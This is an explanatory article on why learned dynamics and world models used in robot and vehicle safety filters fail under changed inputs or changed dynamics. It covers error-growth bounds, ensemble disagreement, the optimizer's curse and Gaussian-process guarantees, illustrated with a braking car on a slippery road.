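# How learned dynamics models fail outside their training conditions, and why safety constraints that rest on them become unreliable

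## How a learned dynamics model is used to enforce a safety constraint

A dynamics model predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. For a car, the state might be its position and speed, the action a pressure on the brake, and the next state its position and speed a tenth of a second later. Engineers have long derived such models from the laws of physics. A computer instead fits a *learned* dynamics model to records of the system's past behavior, which makes prediction possible even when nobody can write down the equations. Robots and automated vehicles use these predictions to choose actions and to rule others out. A safety constraint is a condition that the system's states or outcomes must satisfy, such as a minimum distance from people. Many systems enforce one by checking whether the model's predictions satisfy it. This check is reliable only where the predictions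 are accurate, and they are least trustworthy in conditions that the training data did not include.

A system can become unsafe well before it breaks any rule, so checking whether it is breaking one now is not enough. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that is not a failure, from a safe set, which contains only states from which the system can avoid failure indefinitely. The drone is in the constraint set but outside any safe set. Detecting this requires a dynamics model to predict where the drone would go if it braked or turned.

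### Fitting the model and running it forward

A dynamics model is trained on a log of transitions collected while the system acts. Each transition consists of a state, the action taken in it, and the state that followed. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, describe learning as fitting an approximation of the true transition function to such data. In the simplest version, a neural network outputs one predicted next state, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference between the predicted and recorded next states. Chua and colleagues also use networks that output a probability distribution, with a mean and a variance for each quantity in the state, and they adjust the parameters to make the recorded next states as probable as possible. Both procedures optimize accuracy only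 on the logged transitions. The network still outputs predictions for inputs far from the log, but Chua and colleagues warn that the variance it outputs there is arbitrary.

One transition covers only a fraction of a second, so looking further ahead takes a rollout: a chain of predictions in which each predicted state goes back in as the next input. Given a measured state s₀ and a list of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, the model f produces

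s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), s₂ = f(s₁, a₁), s₃ = f(s₂, a₂)

and so on to the end of the list. Only s₀ comes from a sensor. Every later state is the model's own output, so an error at one step becomes part of the input to the next and can grow along the chain.

Position and speed are convenient states, but a household robot has a camera, and each camera image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers. A world model is a learned dynamics model that works from images or other rich observations. Most world models contain an encoder, a network that compresses each observation into a latent state, which is the short internal description the model uses to make predictions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites an influential design by Ha and Schmidhuber that turned frames of 64 by 64 pixels into lists of 32 numbers. Training again uses recorded sequences of observations and actions. The encoder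 compresses the next observation, and the dynamics part learns to predict that compressed version from the previous latent state and the action. Some designs also include a decoder that turns latent states back into images.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Safe World Models* that the latent state is a learned summary of past observations and need not match the physical state. The summary can omit a hazard, because two histories can be equivalent for predicting success at a task and still differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one.

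### Where the constraint meets the model

A planner uses the model to score many candidate action sequences and chooses the best. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a safety constraint to this procedure. Its world model predicts both a reward, which measures progress on the task, and a cost, which measures hazardous behaviour. At every time step the planner encodes the current observation, draws a batch of random action sequences, simulates each one in the world model and adds up its predicted reward and cost. It discards the sequences whose predicted cost exceeds a limit, ranks the rest by predicted reward, and draws a new batch that resembles the best of them. After several rounds the robot executes only the first action of the resulting sequence, takes a new observation and plans again. If too few sequences stay under the limit, the planner ranks all of them by predicted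 cost, lowest first, so it may choose a sequence that exceeds the limit.

Planning at every step takes time, and some robots need an action sooner than a planner can deliver one. A policy is a function that maps the current state directly to an action, and a designer can train one inside the model, so that the trial and error takes place in rollouts. Huang and colleagues do this as well. The problem they set the training algorithm comes down to

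maximise R(π, φ) subject to C(π, φ) ≤ b

where π is the policy, R its expected total reward, C its expected total cost and b the cost limit. The symbol φ stands for the parameters of the world model, and its presence in both expressions matters: the expectations run over the futures that the world model generates, and the real environment appears only in the starting state. A policy can satisfy the inequality exactly and still run up a cost above b on a real floor.

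*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into robot arm movements. Its world model generates video of the predicted results of the arm's proposed movements, while a small separate network predicts the probability that the arm touches an obstacle at each control step. The training algorithm averages the 16 highest probabilities in each rollout and holds the mean of those averages to a budget of 0.2 by raising the penalty on predicted contact when the mean exceeds the budget and lowering it when the mean falls below. Collisions in the generated video cause no physical damage. Once training ends, the policy may run without the world model, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can retain biases from the rollouts it learned from.

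A planner, a policy or a person with a joystick chooses each action, and a safety filter checks it just before execution. When the filter predicts danger, it replaces the action with a fallback. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, observes that an alarm alone is not enough, because preventing an unsafe action requires a component with the authority to intervene. Hsu and colleagues divide filters into a monitor that tests the proposed action, a fallback strategy such as braking to a halt, and an intervention rule that determines how far the fallback replaces the original command.

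Many household accidents, such as coffee overflowing a cup or sweets spilling from an open bag, are hard to define in coordinates but easy to label in images. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore build their filter on a world model. A classifier learns from labelled images which latent states count as failures. Another network then learns, from rollouts inside the world model, a safety value for each latent state, which measures how close the robot will come to failure from there even if it takes the best available evasive actions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe how such a filter checks an action. The world model predicts the latent state the action would produce. If the safety value of that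 state is above a small margin, the action goes ahead, and otherwise the fallback takes over.

Such a filter thus uses the world model twice, to predict the next latent state and to generate the rollouts used to compute the safety value. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that errors in the world model can pass into the safety value. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly computed filter could promise no more than the training data behind its world model and classifier support, so the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

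### Two kinds of uncertainty, and an estimate of one of them

Planners, policies and filters would all be safer with a reliable indicator of when not to trust the model. Attempts to provide one usually start by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing whether a tossed coin will land head or tail with whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but could look the word up in a dictionary, whereas no source gives the result of the toss in advance. For a car, the small random differences between one emergency stop and the next are aleatoric.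 Uncertainty about how the car brakes at a speed it has never driven is epistemic, and a day of testing on a track would resolve it.

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the model's inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two overlapping groups of data points can become fully separable when one more feature is measured. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) apply this to robots, arguing that a quantity that cannot be determined from a model's inputs acts as irreducible noise for that model, even if another instrument could easily measure it.

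The common estimate of epistemic uncertainty is ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of several separately trained models. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several copies of one network, five by default, each starting from different random parameters. Each copy trains independently on the whole dataset, shuffled into a different order. Chua and colleagues also vary the data, training each of their five models on a random resample of the log in which some transitions appear more than once and others not at all. With either method, the models are expected to agree closely where the log holds many transitions, because the data constrain their predictions, and to disagree where it holds few, because the effects of their random starting parameters survive training.

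Computing the disagreement takes one line. Suppose that member m of M predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² for some quantity, and write μ̄ for the average of the means. The formula that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give for the variance of the combined prediction rearranges to

(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The sum over σₘ² averages the members' predicted noise to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The sum over (μₘ − μ̄)² measures their disagreement. Members that output a single point instead of a distribution have no σₘ², so only the disagreement remains. Seo and colleagues use a similar formula with entropies in place of variances, again to remove the noise before measuring disagreement.

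Designers use ensemble disagreement to make decisions in various ways. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confines rollouts to regions where the ensemble is certain enough. Seo and colleagues' filter treats a predicted state as a failure when the uncertainty of the step leading to it exceeds a threshold. Other methods subtract the disagreement from the reward, or cut a rollout short with a penalty. All of these methods proceed when disagreement is low. Khan and Šiljak point out that this relies on two assumptions. Researchers openly state the assumption that disagreement grows where training data were thin, but they usually leave unstated the assumption that anything new in the world will show up as something new in the model's input.

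### Changed inputs and changed dynamics

That unstated assumption holds under some new conditions but not others. Under changed inputs, or covariate shift, the agent encounters unfamiliar states or actions, but the rule that determines the next state stays the same. Under changed dynamics, or concept shift, the same state and action lead to a different next state. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates concept shift with an example from news: the same article can count as local or world news depending on where the newspaper is.

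Suppose a robot pushes a block across a floor and watches it through a camera. Dimming the lights changes only the model's inputs. The images no longer resemble the training images, but the block slides exactly as before. If the floor is polished, the dynamics change, and the block slides past the point where it used to stop, even though the starting image and the push can be identical to ones in the training data. Everyday conditions often change both inputs and dynamics. Rain alters a road's look and its grip, and a model with a camera could learn to connect the two if its training data included wet roads.

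*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that, for prediction in general, detecting a concept shift requires the true outcomes as well as the inputs. This makes changed dynamics hard to notice, because the true outcome for a dynamics model is the next state, which is available only after the robot has acted. The observed prediction error, which is the difference between the model's prediction and the later sensor readings, can reveal the change. But Khan and Šiljak stress that a planner needs the warning before the robot carries out the rollout.

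### A car that cannot stop in time

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a stationary obstacle 40 m ahead. The safety constraint is that the car must stop before it reaches the obstacle. Under full braking, friction slows the car at a rate of μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction, a number that expresses grip, and g is 9.81 m/s². The work that friction does over the stopping distance d, which is μmgd for a car of mass m, has to use up the kinetic energy ½mv². The mass cancels, and

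d = v²/(2μg)

The car's dynamics model was learned from a log of driving on dry road, where the friction coefficient was 0.8. Its state is position and speed, and its action is the brake command. Friction is not an input because it never varied in the log. In a rollout of full braking, the car slows from 20 m/s to 19.2 m/s in the first tenth of a second and stops after 25.5 m. The constraint looks satisfied with 14.5 m to spare, but the road today is slippery, with a friction coefficient of 0.3.

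| | What the model predicts (friction 0.8) | What happens (friction 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | 7.8 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
| Time to stop | 2.5 s | 6.8 s |
| Stopping distance | 25.5 m | 68 m |
| Margin before the obstacle | 14.5 m to spare | 28 m too long |

Even if the car brakes at once, it hits the obstacle at 12.8 m/s (46 km/h), and it may well brake later. A planner that scores sequences by progress can use the 14.5 m of apparent slack before braking. A filter that interferes as little as possible would let the car hold its speed until 25.5 m remained, and the car would then hit the obstacle at 15.8 m/s.

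Disagreement among the members of an ensemble does not reveal the error. Suppose that five members, all trained on the dry-road log, predict stopping distances of 25.3, 25.4, 25.5, 25.6 and 25.7 m. The standard deviation of these predictions is 0.14 m, but the error of their average is 42.5 m, about 300 times as large. Every member received the same speed and brake command as on a dry day. Those inputs are common in the training data, so every member predicts the dry-road stopping distance. Adding more members or more hours of dry-road driving data would not help.

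By contrast, the same car travelling at 40 m/s on a dry road has a true stopping distance of 102 m. The formula still applies, but the speed is new, because no drive in the log went above 25 m/s. The ensemble members have to extrapolate, so their predictions may differ, and that disagreement could trigger a warning.

If the log covered both dry and slippery roads but still had no measurement of friction, ensemble members with probabilistic outputs would all learn to predict a similarly wide range of stopping distances. The uncertainty due to unmeasured friction would then appear as aleatoric uncertainty. A planner that allowed for the whole range would brake early on every road, including dry ones.

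The sensors do detect the slip. After a tenth of a second of braking, the car's speed is 19.7 m/s, but the model predicted 19.2 m/s, an error of 0.5 m/s. By then the obstacle is 38 m away and the car needs another 66 m to stop.

The designer wanted the car to stop short of the obstacle, but the software enforces only that the model predicts no violation. Wang and colleagues state that a planner that reports no violations in the model may still be unsafe if the model leaves out the relevant event. For a car that starts to brake from 20 m/s at 40 m, that event is any road with a friction coefficient below 0.51, where stopping takes more than 40 m. Above that value, the designer's constraint and the software's constraint are both met or both violated, so testing on dry road cannot reveal the difference between them.

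## Mathematical analysis of how prediction errors become constraint violations

For the braking car, a small error in predicted speed after the first step grew until the predicted stopping distance was far too short. In any system, the limit on how far such an error can grow depends on the largest error the model makes in a single step and the factor by which the system magnifies small differences.

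### How error grows along a rollout

The largest one-step error is ε, and the magnifying factor L is the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics. If two identical robots start in slightly different states and take the same action, the distance between their states is multiplied by at most L. With L = 1.1, robots that start 10 cm apart are at most 11 cm apart one step later.

Let eₖ be the distance between the predicted and the true state after k steps. The rollout starts from the true state, so e₀ = 0. At every later step the model begins from a state that is already wrong by eₖ. Even the true dynamics would stretch that gap to as much as L·eₖ, and the model adds a new error of up to ε:

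eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε

Applying this H times gives

e_H ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is 1, the sum is Hε. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the bound this way for latent states. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) prove a version for random dynamics. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum average distance that probability must be moved to turn the predicted distribution into the true one.

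If a robot's model is wrong by at most 1 cm per step and L = 1.1, the error bound reaches 57 cm after 20 steps. Suppose the designer accepts only plans with at least 50 cm of predicted clearance from people. This margin covers the bound through step 18, where it is 46 cm, but at step 19 the bound reaches 51 cm. From then on, a predicted clearance of 50 cm does not rule out a collision. Halving the one-step error extends the covered horizon from 18 steps to only 25.

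| Largest error if ε = 1 cm | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 8.8 cm | 9.9 cm |
| L = 1.0 | 10 cm | 20 cm | 40 cm |
| L = 1.1 | 16 cm | 57 cm | 443 cm |

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which the error stays bounded when L is below 1, grows at most in proportion to the number of steps when L equals 1, and can grow geometrically when L is above 1. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) adds a term, L^H·e₀, for error in the starting state, so a world model whose encoder misplaces the robot by 1 cm could be wrong by a further 6.7 cm after 20 steps.

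Actual errors are often far smaller than the bound. L is set by the state where the dynamics stretch distances most, and a robot may spend little time near it. The bound also assumes that every one-step error has the maximum size and pushes in the same direction. If each error in a one-dimensional system were instead +1 cm or −1 cm at random, the total after 20 steps would have a standard deviation of 14.5 cm. Feedback can also shrink deviations as they arise if the policy keeps steering the robot back to its path. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a smaller bound for systems in which the policy and the dynamics together pull nearby states closer.

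But errors do not always cancel. A model trained on the wrong friction errs in the same direction at every step, and Asadi and colleagues show that the error of a deterministic linear model can equal their upper bound. Better learning methods cannot always prevent exponential growth either. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves this for a related problem, in which a policy learns to copy an expert. It constructs tasks with unstable dynamics on which every learning method's error grows exponentially with the number of steps, up to a fixed cap.

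The bound can fail outside the model's training conditions because the error may exceed ε there. The derivation above requires the one-step error to stay below ε at every state the rollout predicts. Asadi and colleagues also give an alternative bound that uses the learned model's Lipschitz constant and requires the error to stay below ε at every state the real system visits. A designer can estimate ε from held-out transitions in the log, but neither the predicted nor the real states are guaranteed to stay within the region the log covers.

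### From one-step error to expected cost

Some planners, such as the one by Huang and colleagues, compare a total expected cost with a budget instead of checking a distance. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 (safe) and 1 (a violation), and a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ then limits the total to at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

The simulation lemma limits how far the predicted total can be from the true one. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give its standard form. Here ε is the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If ε = 0.001, the model's probability that the robot touches someone in the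 next step is wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points. When the model knows the cost of each state, the lemma reads

|predicted cost − true cost| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because an error in the predicted next state can make the predicted costs of all later steps wrong, and the other because the model can make a new error at every step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the right-hand side is 9.9, and the largest possible cost is 100. If the designer sets a budget of 1, a plan with a predicted cost of zero could have a true cost almost ten times the budget.

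The lemma overstates the danger slightly, since its proof counts some probability as misplaced more than once. Lobel and Parr track how much the two distributions still overlap after each step and obtain

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which is 9.0 for the same numbers. No general bound can be smaller, because they construct a two-state case that reaches this value. Translated into safety terms, the model predicts that a machine will stay safe forever. In reality the machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of a failure that it cannot undo, and every step after the failure costs 1. The predicted cost is 0 and the true cost is 9.0. Over 100 steps, the chance of the failure is about 10%.

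To guarantee an error below a budget of 1, the designer would need an ε of about 0.0001 at every state and action. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement requires changing the model's training objective, because a sharper analysis of the gap would help little.

Bounds of this kind are usually loose. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested one that combines ε with Lipschitz constants on 525 artificial control problems with known answers. The bound held in all of them, but in the median case it overstated the error by a factor of about 29 on one benchmark and 286 on the other. In the worst cases, the actual error reached 99.9% of the bound. A designer can therefore ignore such a bound when estimating typical error, but not when ruling out rare accidents. The bound also requires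 γL(1 + L_π) to be below 1, where L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the policy. The robot with L = 1.1 fails this condition at γ = 0.99 whatever its policy, and the paper leaves such cases as an open question.

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) gives an exact formula for the gap between a policy's true and predicted value. The gap equals 1/(1 − γ) times an average of the model's one-step errors, each weighted by its effect on the predicted future. The average is taken over the states and actions that the policy visits in the real environment. Even large errors about places the robot never goes therefore don't affect the value prediction, but accuracy on the training log helps only to the extent that the robot later encounters similar states and takes similar actions.

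### Changed inputs: the density ratio

How much the resemblance matters follows from a short calculation. Let p(s, a) be the frequency of a state and action in the training data, q(s, a) their frequency in deployment, and err(s, a) the model's error there. Under changed inputs the laws of motion are the same, so err is the same function in both settings, and only the weights differ:

average error in deployment = Σ q·err = Σ p·(q/p)·err ≤ max(q/p) × average error in training

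The quantity q/p is the density ratio. Suppose ramps make up 2% of a delivery robot's training log but 40% of its working day. The ratio on ramps is then 20, so an average error of 0.5 cm in training could become 10 cm at work. This worst case occurs if the model is perfect on flat ground and wrong by 25 cm on ramps. Ramps are so rare in the log that this error barely raises the training average.

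If the log contains no transitions on stairs, p is zero there and the ratio is infinite, so the bound doesn't limit the error. The model may still predict well on stairs if it happened to learn a rule that extends to them, but its training error isn't evidence that it did. Recording some transitions on stairs makes the ratio finite again, so the remedy for changed inputs is data from the missing region.

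An agent can cause the shift itself by improving its policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma with an extra term for the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) credits Janner and colleagues with showing in 2019 that the bound on model error rises as the policy moves away from the data-collecting policy. A planner moves away from that policy by design, because it searches for actions better than those in the data.

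### Changed dynamics: an error floor

Under changed dynamics the density ratio can equal 1 everywhere and the model can still be wrong. Let f_old be the dynamics during training, f_new the dynamics now, and f̂ the learned model. By the triangle inequality, for any state and action,

|f̂ − f_new| ≥ |f_new − f_old| − |f̂ − f_old|

The last term is the model's error about the old world. More data from the old world can reduce it to zero, but the model's error about the new world then equals the size of the change. If a polished floor makes a block slide 1 cm further at each step, a perfect model of the old floor is wrong by 1 cm per step. With L = 1.1, the growth bound again allows an error of 57 cm after 20 steps. Only data from the new floor, or an input that reveals the change, can reduce the remaining error.

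The size of the change depends on how it is measured. Asadi and colleagues note that total variation distance is 1 whenever two distributions have no outcome in common, however close together the outcomes are. If the block's motion is deterministic, moving its endpoint by 1 cm or by 1 m gives a total variation distance of 1. Lobel and Parr's formula then bounds the error only at 99 out of 100, which is almost no restriction. The Wasserstein distance would equal the displacement, 1 cm or 1 m, so the growth bound is far more informative than the simulation lemma for small physical changes.

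Some methods trust a model where its ensemble members agree, which assumes that this floor is negligible. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026), for example, confines its filter to a region where ensemble disagreement is low and assumes that the model has negligible bias there. That assumption fails when every ensemble member learned from the old dynamics, as in the braking example.

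### Model exploitation and the optimizer's curse

So far, we have treated the actions as fixed in advance. A planner instead uses the model's predictions to choose actions, so an action can rank highest either because it is good or because the model's errors make it look better than it is. This leads to model exploitation, where optimization steers the agent towards behaviour that does well in the model but badly in reality.

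Decision analysts call the statistical core of the problem the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out Smith and Winkler's 2006 analysis. When several options have the same true value and each is estimated with independent, zero-mean Gaussian error, each estimate is right on average, but the highest one is too high on average. The expected excess is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation for 1,000 options gives about 3.2.

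The bias does not depend on equal values or Gaussian errors, which only make the calculation easier. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error on the truly best option, which averages zero. Differences between the options reduce the bias, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the bias from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart.

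Suppose a planner considers 1,000 paths past a person, each of which would actually leave 20 cm of clearance, and its prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10 cm. The path with the greatest predicted clearance will appear to leave about 52 cm. A safety constraint that requires 50 cm would wrongly accept a single random path only about once in 740 tries, but the chance that it accepts at least one of the 1,000 is 74%. Even if the planner doesn't prefer paths with more clearance, discarding every path that fails the check selects for errors that overstate clearance.

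Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study the effect in chemistry and machine-learning design, where a model also screens candidates before an expensive test. They prove that if the errors have mean zero, standard deviation σ and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the expected overestimate is at most 2σ√(ln N) for N candidates. With 1,000 candidates, this upper bound is 5.3σ, and their lower bound for a case with independent Gaussian errors is about 2σ. Screening a million candidates instead of a thousand raises the upper bound by only 41%.

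A dynamics model's errors on different candidates are rarely independent, because the same network evaluates every candidate and the candidates often pass through similar states. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error can be split into a part shared by all candidates and a part of its own. Only the second part affects which candidate is selected, so the overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 3.2 standard deviations to 1.0. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Perfect correlation removes the bias, and they note that negative correlation increases it.

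Errors that affect all options similarly do less harm when choosing between actions than when checking a safety constraint. Ariq and Ahmad show that an error shared by two policies cancels when one compares them, so a model with poor absolute predictions can still rank policies correctly. A constraint compares a prediction with a fixed threshold, so the error does not cancel. If the model fails to account for a slippery floor, it may understate the danger of all 1,000 candidates by a similar amount. Choosing among them then adds little extra bias, but every candidate that seems to meet the constraint may violate it.

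Ariq and Ahmad also looked for the curse in two simulated locomotion tasks, using 45 trained policies for each. They measured how much performance was lost by choosing the policy the model ranked highest instead of the actual best one. In the walking task, this loss rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalized scale as the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32. In the running task, the loss started out tiny and shrank. They then trained ten policies per task further against the fixed model. Real performance dropped, and predicted performance also dropped on average, but by less. One policy's real score fell from 329 to 150 while its predicted score stayed at about 372. The model's predictions mostly failed to reflect the damage, which is a different failure from predicting ever higher scores.

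*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) analyzes systems with finitely many states and actions in which the planner can vary its policies continuously. It proves that a model of such a system prefers the worse policy in at least one pair, unless it rates all policies equally or orders them exactly as reality does. A simplified model that misses only some of the differences between policies therefore also reverses at least one. The result still holds if the planner considers only policies that are close to optimal.

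Their theorem establishes that a reversal exists, but a reversal may be too small to matter. They therefore also ask when the model and reality can disagree about a pair by more than a tolerance ε on both sides. No such pair exists as long as the effective planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

where δ is the largest total variation distance between the two sets of dynamics and costs lie between 0 and 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, H is about 33 steps, a third of the horizon that γ = 0.99 implies. The formula applies equally to old and new dynamics. If the change is deterministic, δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 2 steps.

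### Why a low average error says little about rare violations

Two models can have the same average error of 1 mm but different risks of collision with a safety margin of 50 cm. The first is wrong by 1 mm on every candidate path, so its errors never cause a collision. The second is perfect on 999 paths out of 1,000 and overstates the clearance by 1 m on the remaining one. A planner that draws 1,000 candidates from the second model has a 63% chance of including at least one path with the large error, and if the paths are otherwise similar, it picks one of those paths.

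Ma and Zhao prove in general that if a model badly overestimates a share p of candidates, the chance that the planner's top choice among N candidates is one of them can be of the order of N·p, up to a maximum of 1. They also construct models with accuracy scores arbitrarily close to perfect that rank the worst available candidate first. When the planner compares 1,000 candidates, their guarantee limits the chance of a bad choice to 1 in 1,000 only if p is at most one in a million.

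Certifying a failure rate of ρ by testing the model on random candidates takes on the order of N/ρ real trials, or about a million here. Ma and Zhao recommend using the model to select candidates and then testing only those, which measures the failure rate directly. About 3,000 trials without a failure would then support a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. For a robot, each trial means carrying out the selected action on the real machine or in an accurate simulator. The result no longer holds once engineers retrain the model or the conditions drift.

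## Mathematical safety guarantees for learned models and the assumptions they need

A learned model can support a safety guarantee without being accurate if each prediction has an error range that contains the true value. Suppose a model predicts that a robot will pass a person with 80 cm to spare, and the planner requires 50 cm. If the prediction is off by at most 20 cm, the planner can accept the path. If it might be off by 40 cm, the planner rejects the path and looks for a wider one. The less accurate model makes the robot slower but no less safe. Researchers have proved such guarantees for Gaussian processes, for ensembles of neural networks, and for any model whose errors they can calibrate on held-out data. All of these proofs depend on assumptions that new conditions can violate.

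### Gaussian-process bounds

A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function from measurements at a limited number of inputs. For every input z it gives a mean μ(z), which serves as the prediction, and a standard deviation σ(z), which is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how similar the function's values at two inputs should be, and the kernel determines how quickly σ grows.

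Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, split the true dynamics into a part that engineers can derive from physics and an unknown error g, which a Gaussian process learns. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, do the same. Both rely on the theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

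|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β·σ(z)

for all states and actions z simultaneously, however many measurements the system has taken. The multiplier is

β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where B is an upper limit on the complexity of g, λ describes the size of the measurement noise, and γ is the most information that the measurements could have provided about g.

Because the bound holds for all inputs simultaneously, it protects a planner from the optimizer's curse. If every range contains the true value, so does the range for the path the planner chooses. Ranges that are only guaranteed individually, each with 95% probability, do not give this protection.

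Koller and colleagues extend the one-step range to a whole plan. Their planner starts from the measured state and computes an ellipsoid that contains every next state the range allows. It then computes a second ellipsoid that contains every state reachable from the first, and so on. It accepts a plan only if all the ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and the last one lies inside a region where a backup controller is known to keep the system safe. If the planner finds no acceptable plan at the next step, the system completes the previous plan and then switches to the backup controller. Under the theorem's conditions, the probability that the system ever violates a constraint is at most δ. A δ of 0.01 therefore means a risk of at most 1% over the entire period of operation, not 1% per step.

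Berkenkamp and colleagues instead guarantee that the system can always return to a resting point. They use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall at every step, and check that it falls for every outcome in the range. The system then takes measurements where the model is most uncertain within the region that passes this check, which narrows the ranges and lets the region grow. In their simulation, a pendulum balanced upright throughout training, although the physics-based part of its model had too low a mass and no friction.

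The proofs require g to be a weighted sum of kernel functions. The complexity of g is its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is small for a gentle curve and large for one with steep ripples. With a continuous kernel, the space contains no functions with jumps, so a sudden loss of grip at the edge of an ice patch violates the condition for any B. The system must also measure its full state, and g must remain the same function throughout.

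The braking car illustrates the effect of each kind of shift. Suppose engineers measure its deceleration 100 times at 20 m/s on dry road, with noise of 0.2 m/s². They choose a kernel with a prior standard deviation of 1 m/s² and a length scale of 5 m/s, so values at speeds several times 5 m/s apart are almost unrelated. With B = 2, γ = 23 and δ = 0.01, β is about 6.3.

- **At 20 m/s on dry road**, σ is 0.02 m/s² and the range is 7.8 ± 0.13 m/s². The car can brake late and still be safe.
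- **At 40 m/s on dry road**, the speed is four length scales from any measurement, so σ returns to 1 m/s² and the range widens to 7.8 ± 6.3 m/s². The planner has to allow roughly 500 m for stopping, although 102 m would be enough. The car is very cautious, and the guarantee holds.
- **At 20 m/s on the slippery road**, the range is still 7.8 ± 0.13 m/s², but the true value is 2.9 m/s², about 245 standard deviations from the prediction. The guarantee no longer applies, and σ gives no sign of this.

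### The dispute over the complexity limit

The experiments in both papers replace the theoretical multiplier with a fixed β = 2. Koller and colleagues explain that the theoretical value can be too conservative. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that with β = 2 the bound has a high probability of holding at each state separately, but not of holding at all states at once. If the errors are Gaussian, the true value at one state lies within two standard deviations of the prediction about 95% of the time, but the chance that this holds at all of 100 states with independent errors is below 1%. Errors at neighbouring states are correlated, which raises that chance by an amount that depends on the kernel.

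Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) criticise this practice in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. They examine a closely related method that tunes a controller's settings on the real machine and tries only settings that a Gaussian process predicts to be safe. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation of the popular SafeOpt family of such algorithms used a constant like 2, so the guarantee no longer held. In their numerical experiments, such constants led to significant violations of the bound, even in fairly easy cases.

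Newer formulas solve this problem by giving a valid β that is easy to compute and only slightly larger than the usual constants. Fiedler and colleagues' more serious objection concerns B, which these formulas also need. Engineers may know a machine's mass, top speed or motor strength, but nobody can currently convert such knowledge into an upper limit on an RKHS norm. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the algorithm a B that was too low, significant safety violations followed. But a very high B can make the system too conservative, as *PACSBO* (2024) points out.

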